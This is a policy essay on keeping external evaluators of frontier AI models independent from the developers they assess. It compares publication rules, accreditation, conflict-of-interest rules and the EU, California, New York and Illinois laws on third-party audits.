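British government researchers work under a publication protocol from Government Social Research, their professional body within the civil service. Under the protocol, departments should publish the research they commission, normally within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version, and make clear who is responsible for its release. The rule is meant to stop departments from delaying or withholding unwelcome findings.

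The 12-week period begins only when the department agrees that the report is final, so a long argument over the draft postpones the deadline. A department that cannot block a report also has more reason to fight over its wording. *Missing Evidence* (2016), an inquiry by the retired judge Stephen Sedley, found that few departments kept a central register of the research they had commissioned, which makes it hard to notice that a report is missing.

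A department can also publish a report where few people will notice it. A respondent in *Evaluation under contract* described a study that one government had commissioned and the next received. The department put it online among "historical research" that it had, in the respondent's words, effectively disowned.

The British deadline of 12 weeks would be too long for AI audits, because a report that met it could appear after the model's successor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about two months between the leading developers' model releases.

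The World Bank instead changed whom its evaluators answer to. Its Independent Evaluation Group, which assesses whether the Bank's projects worked, reports to the Bank's board rather than to the managers of those projects. The board represents the member countries and appoints the group's head, who normally cannot take another job at the Bank afterwards. Managers therefore have little to offer or threaten the head with. The protection is weaker for other staff, who may hope to work elsewhere in the Bank, and it does not cover pressure from the board itself.

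House (2013), in *Evaluation's Conflicted Future*, writes that most people in Washington who objected to what was happening in the years before the 2008 financial crisis were ignored or silenced. Only those with an independent base, such as the Congressional Budget Office, could keep up their criticism. House also cites the philosopher Michael Scriven's principle that no organisation should rely entirely on one of its units for information about that unit's performance.

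A developer could copy part of the World Bank's arrangement without waiting for a law by having evaluators report to a board committee instead of the team launching the model. That would help directors who want to hear bad news, but it would do less for the public because directors also have a duty to the company.

### Second opinions

Under the Program Evaluation Standards, outsiders should be able to review an evaluation. This makes softened findings more likely to be discovered, but only if the reviewers can see the underlying data.

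House describes the case of Infuse, a bone-growth protein that Medtronic sold for spinal surgery. Fifteen surgeons, who together had received $62 million from Medtronic, published 13 clinical trials of it without reporting serious complications, including cancer and infections. Five other surgeons examined the evidence and found complications in 10 to 50 per cent of patients. Medtronic later gave Yale University a grant to review the studies from the original data.

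Good methods alone don't prevent commissioner influence. Most drug trials assign patients at random and keep both doctors and patients from knowing who gets the drug. But House lists ways a sponsor can still get a flattering result, such as comparing the drug with a placebo instead of a competitor, choosing younger patients who suffer fewer side effects, or testing a drug for a chronic illness over a short period.

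It also matters who picks the reviewer. The Home Office, for example, chose the outside experts who reviewed its burglary research. Kalkar and colleagues want disputed findings reviewed by a panel that had no part in the original evaluation. Money for the review would come from a protected reserve, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto it.

### How good is the evidence?

A standard can hardly restrain commissioners who do not know it. When Schmidli and colleagues asked commissioners whether they knew their national evaluation standards, 67 per cent of the 39 in Switzerland said they did, compared with 30 per cent of the 30 in the United States. The American commissioners nonetheless agreed strongly (5.2 on a six-point scale) that a good evaluator's first obligation is to follow defined standards.

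Schmidli and colleagues call this an alarming information deficit and point out that it is hard to correct. Unlike American evaluators, commissioners have no association, so nobody can reach them systematically.

Knowing the standards may not help much either. Commissioners who were more familiar with them expected more independence from evaluators, but Schmidli and colleagues leave it to future research whether familiarity reduces destructive influence. Experienced commissioners used constructive influence more, but this finding rests on at most 23 people, all of whom had used it more than once, so there was little variation to explain. Swiss commissioners knew their standards better than American commissioners did, yet agreed more strongly that evaluators should fit results to the commissioner's expectations and needs.

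The survey also asked commissioners which measures would prevent disputes with evaluators. They could choose several.

| Measure | US (33 people) | Switzerland (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Greater mutual understanding | 82% | 59% |
| Closer cooperation | 55% | 33% |
| A formal evaluation protocol | 46% | 6% |
| Discussing possible negative results | 39% | 18% |
| A published statement by the commissioner | 18% | 12% |
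| Neutral intervention by a third party | 18% | 3% |
| Independent review of the evaluation | 18% | 6% |
| A unit to which people can report problems | 12% | 20% |

The difference over protocols, about 15 Americans compared with 2 Swiss, is too large to attribute to chance, although neither group was a random sample. The survey does not explain the difference. Swiss commissioners may have already used written agreements and seen little to gain from another, or they may have disliked the formality.

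In both countries, the most popular measures, such as understanding the other side better, were those that required commissioners to give up the least power. The question was also about preventing disputes, which an evaluator can do by giving in to the commissioner. The table therefore indicates which measures commissioners would accept, but it is a poor guide to which ones protect findings.

Letting the commissioner publish a statement beside the report deserves more support than it got. A commissioner that can publish its objections has less excuse for demanding changes to the report, and readers see both views. This arrangement would suit AI developers, who already publish long documents about their models.

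House concluded in 2013 that the profession could no longer rely on "stating standards for evaluators to follow and hoping for the best". The better evidence since then supports this conclusion. The strongest comes from the Gujarat experiment, which changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors but did not include a code of conduct.

### Careers and go-betweens

Many of the British academics in the LSE survey resisted pressure over their drafts without any outside body backing them.

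The first safeguard is the academic career. Academics build their reputations on independence, and those who slant results to please a ministry risk losing the respect of the colleagues who decide on promotions and publications. Academics who lose a government contract also usually keep their university salary.

The second safeguard is the research managers inside government. These officials, often researchers themselves, deal with the evaluators day to day and stand between them and the officials and politicians responsible for the policy. One respondent said that research managers "sometimes even see themselves as protecting research integrity" against the demands of policy staff. This protection matters because only 4 per cent of respondents agreed that ministers were prepared to act on research that contradicted their views.

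The LSE group inferred these conditions and did not test them. It surveyed only academics, so it could not compare them with evaluators without academic careers. The go-betweens also had limits, as 59 per cent of respondents thought civil servants changed posts too often to manage research with enough continuity. One respondent complained that the department invited people from the program under evaluation to its meetings, which made it difficult to discuss the program's faults openly because their livelihoods depended on it.

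AI evaluators only partly meet the first condition. An organisation like METR would lose much of its standing if it were caught softening a report, and its donors would presumably notice. But Kalkar and colleagues report that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, and that the two groups often share social networks and ideas about risk. An evaluator whose next job may well be at a developer has little to lose from a reputation for being easy to work with. University researchers already meet the first condition and could serve as evaluators if developers gave them enough access. Brundage and colleagues want all evaluators to have access and finances that stay secure whatever they find, which would give them some of the protection that a university post gives an academic.

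The closest equivalent to a research manager is a member of the developer's safety staff. Many safety staff probably want a critical evaluation to succeed, and some have helped evaluators get better evidence. But they lack a civil servant's job security, and many own shares in the company. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whether or not it was justified, probably made the role less attractive. At the end of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, communications and legal staff had to approve the text. This is nearly the reverse of the British arrangement, in which research managers shield the evaluator from colleagues worried about publicity.

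### The first standards for AI evaluators

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites reviews of the field that found auditors lacked shared standards, tools and protections. Evaluators have begun to write their own standards through the AI Evaluator Forum. The launch announcement, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio and the auditing institute AVERI. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025 and sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, is a former acting director of CAISI, the American government's testing centre.

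AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency. Kalkar and colleagues highlight its independence rule that anyone who holds direct equity in a company, or has an immediate family member who does, should take no part in evaluating it. This is a good rule for a field with many former employees, who often still own shares. Kalkar and colleagues also cite AEF-1 on access problems, where developers withhold information about their models or give evaluators very little time.

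There appears to be no public list of organisations that have adopted AEF-1, and organisations that spoke at its launch have not necessarily adopted it. A voluntary minimum protects evaluators only if nearly all of them insist on it. If a developer wants a veto over publication and approaches four evaluators in turn, each with an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is only 41 per cent (0.8⁴). At 95 per cent each, it is 81 per cent. Developers could compensate for incomplete adoption by promising to offer at least the minimum. There are only a few of them, and the Frontier Model Forum already brings them together, so they should be much easier to reach than the commissioners of program evaluations.

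Governments have concentrated on method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) is a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Several of its recommendations would make a result harder to manipulate:

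- Evaluators should state what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they begin.
- They should record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and why.
- They should use one set of test questions to find the best way of prompting the model and a separate set for the final score.
- They should keep full logs, and record each setting they tried and discarded.

The network also considers preregistration a best practice. The evaluator plans the experiments and drafts the results report before preparing the model for testing. This goes further than most program evaluation protocols, and would let the parties argue about what counts as "inadequate" before anyone knew whether the word applied.

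But the guidance has no rules on who pays, what conflicts of interest an evaluator must disclose, or whether a developer may block a report. An evaluator could follow all of it under a contract that let the developer veto the report. The guidance also covers only automatically graded tests of what a model can do. It excludes attempts to break safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, which produce many of the verdicts a developer would most want to influence.

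The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a member of the network, has gone a little further. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists potential conflicts of interest among the things evaluators should disclose at a minimum. UK AISI says the piece argues for maximum transparency, except for details such as biological test questions or methods of defeating safeguards.

### Shares, jobs and side work

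Recusal works well for conflicts that someone can look up, such as a shareholding. It works less well for friendships, or for the hope of a job, because the person affected may not recognise the conflict or want to admit it. Kalkar and colleagues say that political and ideological conflicts are harder still, and call for more research on them.

A cooling-off period makes auditors wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. American law, for example, in effect imposes a one-year wait for senior financial posts at listed companies. An AI evaluator could write a similar rule into its employment contracts, and could also keep new recruits off evaluations of their former employers.

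A year's ban on the best-paid jobs in the field would put some candidates off, and some courts would refuse to enforce it. A narrower rule would deter fewer people. It could, for instance, forbid evaluators from discussing a job with a developer while evaluating it, and require anyone who receives an offer to report it and step aside.

Kalkar and colleagues also want to bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. American law already bars financial auditors from selling many of the services they once sold to the companies they audit. An evaluator that had advised a developer on its safeguards would later be assessing its own advice. The rule would probably affect large consultancies most, since they have more services to sell.

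### Who evaluates the evaluators

None of these rules has much force if nobody checks that evaluators follow them. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, interviews people who assess AI systems for businesses. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first, because clients cannot tell which evaluators are competent. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN thinks that an evaluator paid by its client will always look partial, and that an accreditor should oversee evaluators and make sure they follow the rules. Established firms have a commercial interest in accreditation because it can keep out newcomers, but their argument is still fair.

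Kalkar and colleagues have the most detailed plan. They would create a body that decides which organisations qualify as independent verifiers, and for what kind of work. The body would inspect a sample of finished evaluations but do none itself. It would choose some at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failings could lose its status.

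An overseer could test evaluators with simulated cases mixed into their ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do with their examiners. For example, it might plant a known fault in a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. This would be a good test of skill but a weaker test of independence, since an evaluator who finds a planted fault may still soften the report when a real client objects.

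A separate arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and its decisions would bind both sides. A developer that refused a request would have to propose an alternative. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

Most of these safeguards do not exist. Kalkar and colleagues say there are not yet any criteria for accrediting AI evaluators or institutions to accredit them, and they propose phasing in the requirements as methods improve. Staffing would also be a problem, because the new bodies would need to recruit from the few hundred people who already do this work. If they hired mainly from developers and the developers' usual evaluators, their staff could share the blind spots they were supposed to catch.

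The plan is also more ambitious than the rules most program evaluators work under. Evaluators have had professional codes for decades, but mostly without a body to oversee them. AI auditing may need such a body sooner, because so few outsiders can see the evidence behind an auditor's conclusions.

### Being willing to lose the client

The safeguards differ in what they need in order to work against a developer that resists.

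| Safeguard | Can AI evaluators use it now? | What it needs if the developer resists |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Yes | An evaluator willing to refuse the work |
| Protocol agreed before testing | Yes | A contract that lets the evaluator publish it |
| Recusal and limits on job talks | Yes | Little, since the evaluator controls its own staff |
| Minimum terms such as AEF-1 | Yes | Nearly all evaluators to insist on them |
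| Reporting to the developer's board | Only if the developer agrees | Directors who want to hear bad news |
| Review by a second evaluator | Partly, for tests on public models | A power to share confidential evidence |
| Publication deadline | Only if the contract includes one | A body that can order publication |
| Accreditation and inspection | No | A new institution, and a reason for developers to use accredited evaluators |
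| Binding arbitration over access | No | Legal authority over developers |

The safeguards that evaluators can adopt by themselves mostly restrict their own conduct. Restricting the developer requires either its consent or a body with power over it. Until such a body exists, an evaluator's only strong response to an improper demand is to withdraw from the audit.

An evaluator that relies on a few clients can lose much of its income by turning one down. Apollo has promised to refuse work that would misrepresent its research, and it is more likely to keep that promise if it can afford to. Savings make refusing easier. If one developer provides $1.5 million of an evaluator's yearly income, a reserve of the same size gives the evaluator a year to replace that income.

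A resignation is also of little use to others unless it is public. When an auditor resigns from a listed American company, the company must announce it within days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor can then say publicly whether that account is accurate. An AI evaluator bound by a broad confidentiality clause may be unable to disclose that it resigned or why.

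## What laws require of external evaluation

A law can give an evaluator what a professional code cannot, such as a right to see records or a publication deadline that binds the developer. But as of December 2026, neither the European Union nor any American state strictly requires frontier developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code whose signatories commit to external evaluation. California requires developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, and New York will require the same from January 2027. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

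### The EU's voluntary code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary might, but lets their own staff do this.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further in its chapter on safety and security. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

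Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk and in testing models, proper information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The qualifications do not limit how much an evaluator may earn from the developer.

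One of two exceptions lets a developer skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exception should seldom cover a new flagship model, which is normally meant to outperform its predecessor, and is more useful for smaller and cheaper versions. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and the earlier model may be one that went on sale before the Code existed and that no outsider ever evaluated.

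The other exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The developer must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable because there are so few evaluators, but it does not specify what terms the developer must offer. If a developer insisted on a veto over publication and every good evaluator refused, it could claim it had tried and failed. The Commission might well reject that claim, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

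The Code's terms on access are better than common practice. Under it, evaluators should get adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the risk, this can include the model's reasoning traces, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas many current assessments last only days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" access means. The objection is only partly fair. The Code lists kinds of access, but the phrase "as appropriate" lets the developer make the first decision about which of them an evaluator needs.

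Developers also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's tests without permission. A developer that kept the test questions could train its next model to pass them. It could also anticipate a bad result and prepare its objections before the evaluator had finished.

The Code protects publication much better after a model's release than before it. Under its rules on monitoring released models, signatories give some outside evaluators free access and may not retaliate against those who follow certain conditions. They normally may not delay or block publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. The rules on evaluation before release contain no such limit, so a contract like OpenAI's, which requires written approval for publication, appears compatible with them. Signatories include any available reports from evaluators in the risk report they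 send to the Commission's AI Office. They publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Three American states

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share much of their wording. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

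California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including its approach to using third parties. With each new model, it must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

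The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which makes any promise of external evaluation in the framework enforceable. This gives a cautious developer a reason to promise little. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out the audit requirement.

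New York's history is similar. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that the original bill would have required developers to hire auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general, but that legislators removed these requirements after concerns about cost and effectiveness. The governor signed the law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same disclosure about evaluators as California's law.

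Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the act's main safety requirements. This requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

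More states may require third-party audits. A bill in the New York State Senate would add yearly third-party verification to the RAISE Act, and the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* contains an audit requirement worded much like the one in Illinois. Under both, the developer would choose the auditor.

### The laws side by side

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
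|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is external evaluation required? | Signatories commit to it, with two exceptions | No, only disclosure | No, only disclosure | Yes, a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer, if it uses one | As in California | The developer, but neither may have a financial interest in the other |
| Who pays? | Not specified for evaluation before release | Not specified | Not specified | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
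| What access is guaranteed? | Adequate access, information and time | None | None | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| What must the developer publish? | A summary of its risk report, where necessary | Summaries of its risk assessments and of evaluators' involvement | As in California | The audit report, with redactions, and a summary |
| What if it suppresses a report? | No specific penalty | No specific penalty | No specific penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
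| What if it misleads the evaluator? | No specific penalty | Up to $1 million for some false statements | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for some false statements | As in New York |

The EU Code and the Illinois act both provide for outside scrutiny. An evaluator under the Code tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, while an auditor in Illinois checks whether the company has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own framework. If the framework says the company will run a certain test before each release, the auditor checks that the company ran it but need not assess whether the test was good.

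The developer therefore writes much of the standard that the auditor applies, and so has at least as much influence as the departments that set the questions in the LSE survey. The Illinois auditor can look beyond that standard in one respect, because the requirements it audits include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor could reasonably ask whether the evidence supports what the company has told the public.

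**Access.** The Illinois auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the act. This is the strongest right to documents in any of the four texts. But the act does not mention testing an unreleased model or interviewing staff, and a developer could argue that a compliance audit needs neither. The developer may also make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions against theft are sensible, but without notes it will be hard for the auditor to defend a disputed finding or for a second auditor to check it.

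**Publication.** In Illinois, the developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can argue over drafts, but it cannot postpone the deadline by refusing to agree that the report is final, as a British department can.

A suppressed report will also be much easier to notice than a silent exit from METR's Frontier Risk Report exercise, because everyone will know that each large developer must produce a report every year.

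The Illinois act lets the developer redact the audit report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The act gives the auditor no right to dispute a redaction or to tell readers whether its conclusions depend on the missing material. State officials also receive only the redacted report. The act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, but does not give them an express right to demand one.

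**Penalties.** Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the fines in Illinois copy New York's and that only the attorney general can enforce them. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.015 per cent of that revenue, or about 80 minutes of sales. If a damning audit would cost the developer $50 million in lost business, paying the fine would be cheaper than publishing the audit, though the missing report would attract attention. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, that would be $600 million.

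None of the laws makes deceiving an evaluator a specific offence. The three states' bans on false statements are not limited to public statements, so a lie to an auditor about catastrophic risk could break them. Each ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Omissions are harder to punish than lies. A developer that gives an auditor 40 incident logs and leaves out the worst has not clearly made a false statement unless it says the set is complete. An auditor should therefore ask for that assurance in writing, as METR did with its checklist in 2025.

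### When a government orders the evaluation

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties itself. Its powers include requesting information, getting access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the company's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model through its interface or to its source code. A developer that refuses access risks the 3 per cent fine.

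As commissioner of such an evaluation, the Commission chooses the evaluator and sets the question. The developer cannot withhold a contract or veto the findings. It still supplies much of the evidence, but can be fined for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information.

The main constraint is staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that ordinary government recruitment would lose the best candidates to bodies like the UK AI Security Institute. If the Commission appoints outside experts instead, it must draw on the same small pool as developers. Experts who hope for future invitations from developers may hesitate to write harsh reports for the Commission.

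The public may also learn little from these evaluations, because Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish them and officials must protect the trade secrets they see. A recall will become known, but the public might not hear about a serious weakness that is found and quietly corrected.

The US government has more influence over developers than its formal powers suggest. Its framework for pre-release access is voluntary, and the June 2026 executive order behind it expressly states that it creates no licensing requirement. But the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. The Lawfare article discussed earlier therefore describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

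This weakens the developer's control over outside testing but doesn't make the testing impartial. The American government buys AI systems and wants American companies to stay ahead of China's, so it may have reasons to overlook a risk or to exaggerate one. Because the details of the framework are secret, outsiders cannot tell what officials test for, what counts as a failure or whether a company can appeal. European law at least sets out the grounds for an evaluation and the penalty for refusing one.

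### The case for and against compulsory audits

Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure alone cannot create justified trust, because many safety details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. This is a good argument against relying only on laws like California's, but it does not settle whether audits should be compulsory. To speed up adoption, Brundage and colleagues mainly suggest clearer insurance coverage for AI risks and audit requirements for systems that governments buy.

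California planned to delay audits until 2030 because there were too few evaluators. Based on a rough calculation, the shortage seems real but manageable. If ten developers each need a yearly audit by ten people for three months, the audits would take 25 person-years. If each developer also releases four models a year, and four people spend four weeks testing each model for each of the EU Code's four risks, that adds about 49 person-years. The total of 74 person-years would occupy about a quarter of a field of 300 people.

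The main problem is likely to be a shortage of specialists, since an expert in cyberattacks cannot stand in for a virologist. A legal duty with a start date gives organisations a reason to train more people, which the voluntary market has been slow to do. But if the law takes effect before enough specialists are trained, developers will hire whoever is available. The Illinois requirement starts in 2028, less than 14 months from now, which seems tight.

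Critics worry that compulsory audits will become a box-ticking exercise. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing but share this worry, and they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors.

The Illinois act contains some protection against empty reports. Auditors must describe their methods and what they examined, explain any material deviation from the law's requirements, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. They must also have access to technical expertise in frontier AI safety. But the act creates no body to inspect their work, and a developer can make its own framework easier to satisfy. The strongest objection to the act as written is therefore that audits could become box-ticking, though this objection is weaker against a law that lets the auditor decide what needs testing.

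METR's near misses showed that thieves can target auditors. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they pay to attack their systems. That comparison is reassuring about trade secrets, but less so about material that could help someone build a weapon. Having auditors read such material on the developer's premises is probably worth the inconvenience.

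The American laws largely spare smaller firms the cost of external evaluation by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from their heaviest duties. A $2 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 0.4 per cent of its revenue. The EU Code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies, which can also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation.

Exempting companies by revenue has a drawback, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company could raise $5 billion from investors and train a very capable model before selling anything. Illinois would require the company to publish some basic facts about the model once it was released, but would not require an audit.

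A related complaint is that a developer could end up paying for several similar audits under what Levi and colleagues describe as an emerging patchwork of state laws. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. States could reduce the burden further by accepting one another's reports.

### What a developer could still do lawfully

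Suppose a developer gets its first Illinois audit in 2028, and the auditor finds that the company skipped several promised tests. The developer has to publish the finding, but it can then rewrite its framework to promise fewer tests, publish a justification, and hire a different auditor for 2029. The new auditor may honestly report full compliance with the revised framework.

The act does not require the developer to explain why it changed auditors, and it does not limit how long a developer may keep one it likes. The ban on linking fees to results would not have prevented any of this, but assigning auditors through a third party, as in Gujarat, would have stopped the developer from picking a replacement.

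The act's conflict rules also apply mainly to organisations. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. If a member of the audit team owns shares in the developer, the report must disclose the conflict, but the act does not expressly require that person to step aside, although the voluntary standard AEF-1 does.

The four texts also do not restrict what a developer may ask for when it comments on a draft. The developer can ask for a softer verdict, and the published report does not have to mention the request.

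Employees get little protection when they help an outside evaluator. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois cover staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, but not the evaluators themselves. The rules protect these staff for reporting a danger or violation to certain officials, to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate, but do not list outside evaluators among the recipients. If a company dismissed an employee for telling METR about a missing incident log, these rules would not clearly protect the employee, even if the log contained evidence of a catastrophic risk.
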